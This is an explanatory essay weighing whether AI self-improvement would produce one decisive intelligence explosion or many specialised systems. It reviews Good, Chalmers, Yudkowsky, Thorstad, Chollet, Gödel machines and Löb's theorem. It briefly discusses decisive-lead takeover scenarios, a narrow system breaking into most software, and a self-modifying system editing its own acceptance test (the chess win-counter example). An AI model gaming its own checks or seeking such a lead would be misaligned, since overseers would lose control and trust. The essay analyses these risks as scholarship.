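# Would self-improving AI produce one decisive intelligence explosion or a series of specialised systems?

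## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Humans may do part of the work. Since each round could make the builders more capable, some researchers expect the process to speed up and soon take AI far past human ability. Others expect the gains to come field by field, in different systems and at different times. People argued about this for decades with almost nothing to measure, until AI companies began handing parts of their own research to the systems they were building in the 2020s.

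### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument in its modern form comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

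Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity* (1993). No one did. Good's guess that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better, because the leading AI companies build artificial neural networks. He declined to guess about later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them all.

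Good only implies that the process repeats. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the repetition explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describing how one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including designing AI. Philosophers have also restated Good's few sentences as a formal argument with numbered premises.

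Good's definition includes the word "every", so his machine already surpasses people at everything before the loop starts. The passage therefore gives no reason to think that the loop itself produces all-round ability. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the loop just as well, and its descendants might or might not be good at medicine or diplomacy.

Later writers kept the emphasis on speed but changed the standard of comparison. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described the explosion as a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, rather than just the cleverest individual. For comparing outcomes, it is enough to define an intelligence explosion as a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability rise much faster than human research alone would. This definition leaves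 open how many domains the rise covers and how many systems share in it.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI company builds a *model*, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question in English, into an output, such as an answer. The model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During *training*, a computer runs the model on a huge number of examples or practice tasks and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training takes a great deal of *compute*, or processing power, which depends on how many specialised chips a developer has and how long it can run them. Compute also limits how many experiments a research team can try and how many copies of a finished model can run at once.

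A model on its own only produces outputs. An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal over many steps. For example, it might write a file, run a program, read the error message and try again. The *harness* is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model can get more done in a better harness, so "improving the AI" may mean retraining the model or rewriting the harness, which is ordinary code.

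To find out whether a change helped, developers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from the company that makes the Claude models, describes two. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real codebase and bug report and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. In CORE-Bench, it receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models now score near the maximum on both, so these benchmarks can no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. Each also covers only one kind of work, so a model's perfect score at fixing bugs is weak evidence that it can, for example, run a clinical trial.

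### How much of the loop the machines run

AI companies disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported that some include any AI contribution to improving a model, while others include only AI that pursues the goal with full autonomy. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) applies it to any process that lets AI speed up the development of future AI. Ord's definition is broader still. It ranges from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and it includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build something entirely new. It applies whether the gains explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or quickly fizzle out.

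The process has been running for years on the broad definition but has not begun on the narrow one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Ord's early examples include a 2016 project in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 project in which it designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in neural networks.

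The broad sense is more useful here because AI's share of the work can rise gradually, and the consequences may arrive well before that share reaches 100%. It needs a scale, though, to distinguish an autocomplete tool from a self-designing machine. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes one from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, with levels from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, it handles large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises. At AL5, it finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved.

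For example, a training run may become slow. At AL3, an engineer tells the agent which part of the code to examine and which fixes to try. At AL4, the engineer asks for a faster run and reviews the result. At AL5, the system notices the slowdown, decides it is worth fixing and fixes it without being asked.

Mint reported that by August 2026 Claude was working at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and at least collaborating on more than 90% of it, but had not reached AL5 on any of it. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). AI's help is already speeding up progress. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were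 improving at about twice the earlier rate.

### Two outcomes and four questions

If AI's share keeps growing, people usually picture one of two outcomes. In a *single decisive explosion*, gains reach nearly all domains together and leave one system or developer far ahead of all others. For example, a successor that writes better training code is also better at chemistry, persuasion and military planning, and other developers are still several rounds behind its owner. In a *series of specialised systems*, improvement comes domain by domain, in different systems and at different times. For example, one system masters mathematical proof, another designs proteins a year later, and some kinds of work hardly change for a decade.

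The choice between one decisive intelligence explosion and a series of specialised systems combines four questions: whether there is a fact about which of two systems is better, how many domains an improvement reaches, how fast gains compound, and whether anyone ends up far ahead. Answering one does not settle the others.

A *general ordering* of intelligence ranks every system as more, less or equally intelligent relative to every other. If one system beats another at every task, we can rank them without a theory of intelligence. But if a newer system proves theorems that an older one cannot, and the older one is better at diagnosing illness, we need a general ordering to call either more intelligent overall, and it is not obvious that one exists. Without one, "each system is smarter than the last" has no clear meaning when new systems are better at some tasks and worse at others.

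Ord points out that several models of recursive self-improvement avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by tracking efficiency, the work a system gets out of each unit of compute. Total AI labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many copies of a system without making any copy more intelligent. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind an efficiency explosion, and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He treats the efficiency version as something of a lower bound, because a system that can improve its efficiency could also work on its intelligence.

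The *breadth* of a round of improvement is the number of domains in which it raises performance. Anthropic expects a system that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, but performance is uneven even within AI research. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models to users. A successor might improve at both kinds of task or at only one.

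**How fast do gains compound?** A self-improvement loop can run forever and still produce a limited total gain. If the first round adds 10 points to some measure of capability, the next adds 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If every round adds 10, progress is steady. If the rounds add 10, then 20, then 40, the result begins to look like Good's explosion, provided the rounds don't also take longer and longer.

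The parts of the work that AI has not sped up also limit how fast a project can go. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, making the coding instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met a version of it, when Claude began producing much more code and human review became a bottleneck. It may not be possible to tell in advance which pattern will occur. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme explosion scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out beforehand.

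**Does anyone end up far ahead?** A *decisive lead* is an advantage so large that no rival or coalition of rivals could resist it or catch up. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all result more likely. A three-month head start matters more when three months contain a year's worth of progress. But the rival may also be using self-improving AI, and it may be able to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or buy more chips, so how capable the systems are doesn't settle whether the head start grows or shrinks.

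An imagined case shows how widely the answers can differ. Three developers, all within a few weeks of one another, find that their models can design their own training for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check whether an answer is right. A year later, each has a system that can prove theorems no living mathematician could and rewrite an operating system overnight. But each system is only about as good as it was a year earlier at judging whether a patient's pain is getting worse, or at drafting terms that two hostile governments would both accept.

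The gains in this story compound very fast across two domains, but nobody has a decisive lead. If one of the three systems is strongest in algebra and another writes the most reliable code, it is unclear whether any of them is the best. Most people would call this an intelligence explosion, but it is not a single decisive one. It is also an odd fit for a series of specialised systems, since three similar systems mastered the same two fields at about the same time.

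Now suppose two of the developers lose their supply of new chips early in the year, and the third gets ahead, still only in mathematics and code. Its system is as narrow as before, but much of the world runs on software, and a system that could break into most of it might not need to be good at anything else. Whether that lead would be decisive depends on how quickly the defenders, with weaker systems, could find and fix the flaws it could exploit.

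## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's few sentences as an argument with explicit premises, so anyone who disagrees has to say which premise fails. Critics have mostly disputed how fast AI would improve itself. Whether the improvement would extend to every kind of ability depends on a different step, which links skill at designing AI to skill at everything else.

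### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, outstrips the cleverest human by as much as the cleverest human outstrips a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. *Equivalence*: people will build AI.
2. *Extension*: once there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
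3. *Amplification*: once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

All three premises are conditional on nothing stopping capable builders from building AI. A war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest could do so, and he calls these defeaters. His timing is loose, allowing centuries for the first AI and decades for each step after it.

One argument for equivalence is that the brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle emulate. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. In 2010 Chalmers gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

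The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but people can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into software may not be extendible either, because making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since whoever trains a human-level system can soon improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. AI companies do much the same with each new model.

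According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to this last example on the grounds that being intelligent at a task differs from being able to improve one's own intelligence at it. This distinction does little to weaken the extension premise, because human developers can make the improvements until AI+, after which the machines have to make them.

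The amplification premise needs the most argument. AI₀ builds the first AI+, called AI₁, which is δ (delta) times as intelligent as AI₀, where δ is greater than 1. If design ability rises in step with intelligence, the best system that AI₁ can build, AI₂, is δ times better than the best that AI₀ could build. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can build AI₃. After n steps the latest system is δⁿ times as intelligent as AI₀, and by mathematical induction the chain has no end.

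The phrase "in step with" expresses what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker and that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. The 49th generation reaches that level. If each gain is only half the one before, the total gain never reaches 22%. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, thought shrinking gains more likely, because most AI research had made easy gains at the start and met great difficulty later.

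Chalmers answers this only briefly. He suspects that a 10% gain in ability would produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance, even though the difference in their design ability was relatively small.

He also admits that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. Anyone can convert a measure on which it succeeds into one on which it fails, for example by taking logarithms. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match people's intuitive judgements. That still leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and some of the later disputes are about scales.

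### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

So far the argument assumes that there is one quantity called intelligence. Chalmers thinks it can do without that assumption, and he replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is *self-amplifying*, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with even more. It might be programming ability. H is a capacity people care about, which might be the ability to do science or some kind of reasoning.

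Formally, let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could build. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if people can build a system with a higher G than their own and if, along the line of systems descending from them, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least that factor. The same induction then follows. It still relies on the proportionality thesis, but only for a single capacity, and it is easier to believe that better programmers write systems that program better than that cleverer beings always make better designers.

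The argument needs a separate premise about H. Chalmers requires only that G "loosely track" H, a weak condition meaning that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. In his illustration, a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows 10% per generation, G is up a hundredfold after 49 generations and H after 73. Another capacity might need a millionfold rise in G for the same gain, which would take 145 generations. In theory all of these capacities explode, but people would see one field transformed well before the next, and the last transformation might never happen if G hit a ceiling first.

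A general explosion therefore requires a self-amplifying capacity that raises nearly all other capacities with it, at about the same time. Chalmers acknowledges that many of the capacities people care about, from making peace to being happy, do not amplify themselves, so they can explode only if they correlate with one that does. He calls the extent of the correlation a substantive open question, though he suspects it is enough to make any explosion interesting. He thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to stop the process, because people or their machines may decline to build successors.

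He weakens the required correlation in two ways. First, it need only hold within some type of system that people could build. Second, it can be indirect, with G correlating with the ability to *create* systems with H. An AI that is very good at designing other AIs doesn't have to be a good physician if it can design an AI that is. The AI physician might then belong to a line of offshoots, outside the main line of successive AI systems.

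This is probably the best route to a general explosion, but it would also look much like a series of specialised systems. One lineage of designers would produce separate medical, legal and military systems, each arriving once the designer had the means to train and test it. The difference from a single all-round system would matter a great deal if each specialist took years of trials, but hardly at all if the designer could produce one for every field in a month.

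### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for better evidence than the Turing example. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware or improve its own algorithms, and the question is how much more thinking this allows it to do.

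He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, though he denies that the comparison proves anything about minds. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how long it takes to arrive.

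If k for thinking is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose improvement grows only with the logarithm of effort, so that a million units of work produce 6 units of improvement. Adding those 6 to the million and repeating the process produces only about 6.000003. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up an economy that still grows exponentially, as it does now. If k is far above 1 and the wait between improvements is short, an explosion follows. Yudkowsky defends this last case.

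His main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection improved hominid brains for millions of years, and he sees no sign that each improvement was harder to reach than the last. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Selection is also bad at keeping small improvements. A mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and when it does, it takes about 875 generations in a population of half a million. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

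Brain size supports the same conclusion. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If better neural algorithms had only allowed hominids to do the same thinking with less tissue, their brains should have shrunk. They grew, so the better algorithms must have made extra tissue more valuable. The growth was also only fourfold, which counts against any model in which each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

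Yudkowsky then "folds in" the curve by considering an AI that improves itself. Selection put pressure on hominid brains from outside, and he takes that pressure to have been fairly steady. A self-improving AI supplies its own pressure, which grows as the AI improves. If steady pressure can raise intelligence at a steady pace, growing pressure should raise it faster and faster.

He concedes that the data are thin. The most impressive gains all come from one species, and brain sizes are almost no guide to the shape of the curve. Selection on brains probably intensified over time, which would explain some of the gains. Part of human success may also be a one-time benefit of language, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. The data also don't cover self-improvement, since natural selection produced these gains and humans have never redesigned their own neurons. Yudkowsky answers that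 humans had no way to do so, whereas an AI could rewrite its code. This is a reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't measure one.

The hominid record is better evidence than anything in Chalmers that one line of improvement can raise ability in many domains. Brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting rivals can also do chess, linear algebra and computer programming, which selection never tested. But selection acted on how hominids fared over their whole lives, while developers train a model on tasks they choose and can score, so the model's gains may not be as broad.

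One detail of Yudkowsky's scenario has already turned out differently. He imagines an AI improving itself until it can predict protein structures, then using that skill to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system built only for protein structures, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, before any self-improving general AI existed.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most systematic attack on this argument. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, so nearly everything he says bears on the amplification premise.

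He begins with the burden of proof. Long periods of accelerating growth are rare and tend to end. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity by 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion. This pattern raises the amount of evidence that amplification needs, though it doesn't refute any premise.

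*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent criticism from academic philosophers, accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. The mathematics is compatible with this position. Ord finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, but also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite.

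Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip researchers kept doubling the number of transistors on a circuit between 1971 and 2014, but their productivity fell eighteenfold. This directly challenges the proportionality thesis, because a designer that is 10% better may face a problem that has become 20% harder.

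Chip progress continued, however, because firms kept adding people and money, and a self-improving AI would supply its own extra researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that many models predicting explosive growth already include falling research productivity. The dispute is therefore about whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, which the analogy with fishing in a pond cannot settle.

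His third reason is bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that cannot speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get, and mines, chip factories and power stations take time to build. This is mostly an objection to the word "soon" in the amplification premise. Yudkowsky had earlier tried to answer it by arguing that an AI would first look for gains that need no new factories, such as better code or rented computers. The size of those gains is unknown, and Thorstad thinks software may have its own bottlenecks.

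The fourth objection is that physical limits will stop growth. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them risks overheating. Chalmers counts a shortage of energy as a defeater. He also accepts that a law of physics may set a ceiling on intelligence, but doubts that human brains are anywhere near it. Thorstad is surely right that growth must stop somewhere, but the amplification premise fails only if growth stops before superintelligence.

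Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each, exponential growth in computing power went with only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If systems improve their successors mainly by giving them more computing power, the proportionality thesis is hard to defend.

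Whether progress looks linear or exponential again depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points of advantage multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders of the argument to produce a metric with exponential gains, and these odds would qualify. But odds are no more clearly a measure of the ability to design AI than ratings are, so the survey doesn't settle the matter.

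His most convincing objections are to the Turing example, which covers only a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Treating design ability as G, the self-amplifying capacity, doesn't make the example work, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

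Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that progress equals effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. Bostrom suggested that the difficulty might fall as systems improve, citing Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, as part of his evidence. His calculation assumed roughly constant effort, but the effort behind those doublings grew about eighteenfold, so they are evidence that improvement was getting harder.

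### Chollet's objection from situation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay against the intelligence explosion in 2017. Unlike Thorstad, Chollet does not grant that machines could have general intelligence. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that intelligence is always specific to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, he says, children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and people with very high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, most human ability comes from language, books, tools and other people, so improving only an AI's "brain" is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result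 that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. If Chollet is right, his argument threatens the correlation premise even more than the proportionality thesis, because there is no reason to expect an ability that fits one situation to carry over to another.

Yudkowsky answers that the theorem averages over worlds without patterns, but our world has patterns. For example, one rule for predicting coin flips always gives heads a 73% chance. A better rule, due to Laplace, starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely and learns the coin's bias from the flips, so after four heads in a row it gives tails a one in six chance. A human can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule can't. Each predictor works on more kinds of coin than the one before, so predictors can be ranked by generality, at least roughly, when the gaps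 are large. The gap between humans and octopuses is large enough that only humans have walked on the Moon.

In the same MIRI reply, Yudkowsky denies that human geniuses show how far intelligence can go, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and within three days surpassed all that humans had learned about the game. This is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly, but weak evidence that it can improve broadly, since AlphaGo Zero played only Go. In 2017, Chollet could describe AI as systems confined to extremely narrow tasks, such as Go or sorting images, but that description is now out of date. A single model can now fix software bugs and reproduce the results of published papers.

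Chollet's other argument is about science, which he regards as an existing self-improving system. Scientists make better computers, which help scientists. Yet science consumes exponentially more people and money while its progress stays roughly linear. Physics, he argued, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history, but he blames human bureaucracies and human brains. Brains have to learn everything from scratch in each generation, whereas an AI could copy what it knows.

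In reply to the wider claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, he points to a graph of world economic output, which has grown exponentially for a long time. But output can grow exponentially while the importance of each decade's discoveries stays constant, so neither fact refutes the other. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with things like technology. A cleverer AI adds to intelligence directly, but how much it adds to techne depends on the tools and institutions around it.

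Chollet held to his view in a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving, but said that fixing one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He called this an intuition, not a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky's reply gives the title of Chollet's essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Lifeboat Foundation reposts it as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a milder title that fits the interview better.

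### What a believer in specialised systems must reject

Someone who expects a series of specialised systems can accept most of Chalmers's argument. They can grant that machines will pass the best humans in a field and that developers will use an extendible method. They can also grant that programming, or the design of AI itself, is self-amplifying, and that the proportionality thesis holds for it for a hundred generations. They can even accept the requirement that G loosely track every other capacity, because it allows the other capacities to arrive many generations apart. They can accept Yudkowsky's high returns on reinvestment too, if those returns occur in only some domains.

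This person must reject the tight correlation, the claim that when G explodes nearly everything else rises with it at about the same time. In the original argument, where a single quantity called intelligence serves as both G and H, they must object at the outset. In the version that separates G and H, they must also rule out the indirect route, in which an excellent designer of AI quickly produces an excellent specialist for every field. Perhaps it could not do so because each field needs its own data, trials and way of telling success from failure. Chollet's essay gives reasons to think so.

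Thorstad's objections don't help much in deciding whether self-improving AI would advance every field or only a few. Progress could be as slow as he expects and still occur in every field together, or it could be very fast but limited to mathematics and code.

The premises don't cover competition between developers, so the argument leaves open whether one developer would end up far ahead. A company that owned the best AI-designing system might also own every specialised system that it built.

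## What "better" means to a system that rewrites itself

Chalmers's chain of ever more capable designers assumes that each new system is better than its maker. Something has to check this before the process discards the old system. The *acceptance test* is the rule, proof or measurement that determines whether a self-improving process keeps a change. When a company retrains a model, the test is usually a set of benchmarks that people choose. A system that rewrites itself runs the test with its own code, which a proposed change may alter.

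Suppose a chess program rates each new version of itself by its wins against a fixed opponent. One candidate plays no better than the current version, but its win counter has been edited to add 50 to any total. If the program installs the candidate before counting, it will use the edited counter and the candidate will pass, whereas the old counter would show no improvement. Counting with the old counter is safer here, but that counter may also have faults, and a program that could never replace it would keep them.

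Most theories of rational choice ignore this problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models put the agent outside its environment, where it never has to reason about its own parts. But a program that can edit its own files is part of the environment it acts on.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The strictest acceptance test is a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to write formulas that refer to themselves.

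The design starts with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. The typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time step t, T is the last step, and E is the expected value, an average over the ways the world might respond. The rewards could be points in a game or hours that a robot keeps running. Thinking takes time, which can reduce the total reward, so the machine has to account for the reward it may lose while searching for improvements.

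The initial software has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world. A *proof searcher* runs alongside it, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, the utility function, and whatever the designers know about the environment. It tries small programs that write proofs, and pairs each proof with a candidate rewrite.

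The proof searcher looks for a proof of a *target theorem*, a statement that switching to the candidate rewrite at a certain moment has higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search. Once the searcher finds one, the machine checks that the moment has not already passed, waits for it, and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

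In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 p.m., an agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying at home hungry, so it makes that change and plans the details later. It doesn't have to calculate the utility of either option exactly, only to know which is higher.

A program that takes every small improvement it finds can get stuck with a version that no small change improves, even though much better versions exist. The Gödel machine avoids this in one sense. It switches to new code only if it can prove that switching now has higher utility than keeping its current code, and the value of keeping the current code includes any rewrites the searcher might find later. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up within the hour, waiting would have higher utility, so the machine could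 not prove that it should switch now. The proof must also account for any further rewrites the new code would make, so the machine needs no separate test for changes to how it improves itself.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that making it is better than waiting for another, not that the new program is the best possible one. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it holds only relative to those axioms, the utility function and the original proof searcher. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine could ruin itself with a change it had proved optimal.

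### What the proof leaves out

The machine's designers have to supply the utility function, which Schmidhuber describes as "arbitrary" and "user-defined" in a later survey, *2006* (2007). The machine can replace the function only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. The first function therefore governs all the later ones, and the acceptance test will not reveal whether it was a poor choice.

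The machine also has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a change is an improvement, even for programs that can simulate their own source code before rewriting it.

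Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because he argues that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists. That seems wrong about how people improve things. Engineers regularly adopt changes they cannot prove useful, including most changes to how they train AI models, after trying them and seeing what happens.

The impossibility results concern programs in general, so a particular rewrite may still be easy to prove better. For example, a machine might start with a long set-up phase in a world where the best policy is to press a lever over and over. A short proof would show that it should stop setting up and start pressing. Most interesting improvements are harder to prove, and even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long.

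The initial proof searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving shorter ones more. If its language has 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If this program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes around 10²³ steps, or a little over a day on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second. If the program were 10 instructions longer, the search would take about 30 million years. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but only after finding a proof that the speed-up is worthwhile.

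Zhang and colleagues report that the builders of today's self-modifying systems have given up such proofs and rely on statistical tests. The tests take much less work, but a system can pass them and still be wrong.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example. A hidden rule takes the last three binary digits of a number, adds up some of them, and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. A learner tests its guess on 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and gets all three right. The guess may still be wrong, because a rule that adds the last two digits and a rule that uses only the first of the three agree on all of these numbers but disagree on 1. Tests on 1, 2 and 4 would have shown whether the guess was right, because each of those numbers has a single 1, in a different position.

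In this case it is easy to see which tests are enough. Lu proves that no general procedure can find a finite set of tests that is sure to expose any difference between arbitrary programs, even when there are only two to compare.

A small error rate may be acceptable for a single change, but errors accumulate when a system makes many changes. If each round of self-improvement has a 2% chance of letting in a harmful change, the chance of at least one harmful change is about 63% over 49 rounds, which is how many Chalmers's chain took to reach a hundred times human intelligence. Proofs are attractive because they could keep this risk close to zero.

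### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs faces another problem when it builds a successor that also relies on them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this case in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their work, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. These agents "tile" because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

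Let T be a consistent proof system that can handle arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Anyone who relies on T would presumably accept the claim "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is that T can prove this claim only when it also proves P. For example, if T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. T cannot do this because it is consistent, so it cannot prove its own reliability in general.

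Suppose agent A wants to build a more intelligent successor, B. Both act only when T proves that the action is safe.

1. Building B is an action, so A must first prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can read B's code. It can therefore prove that B will act only when T proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that B's actions *are* safe, A must also prove that if T proves an action safe, then it is safe.
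4. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this about a particular action only if T already proves that action safe.
5. A would therefore have to consider everything B might do and find a separate safety proof for each action.

If an AI system A could predict what its successor B would do, it would hardly need B. A person can be confident that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves, and A needs the same sort of confidence in B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires a theory of self-trust to work even when the builder cannot predict what its successor will do.

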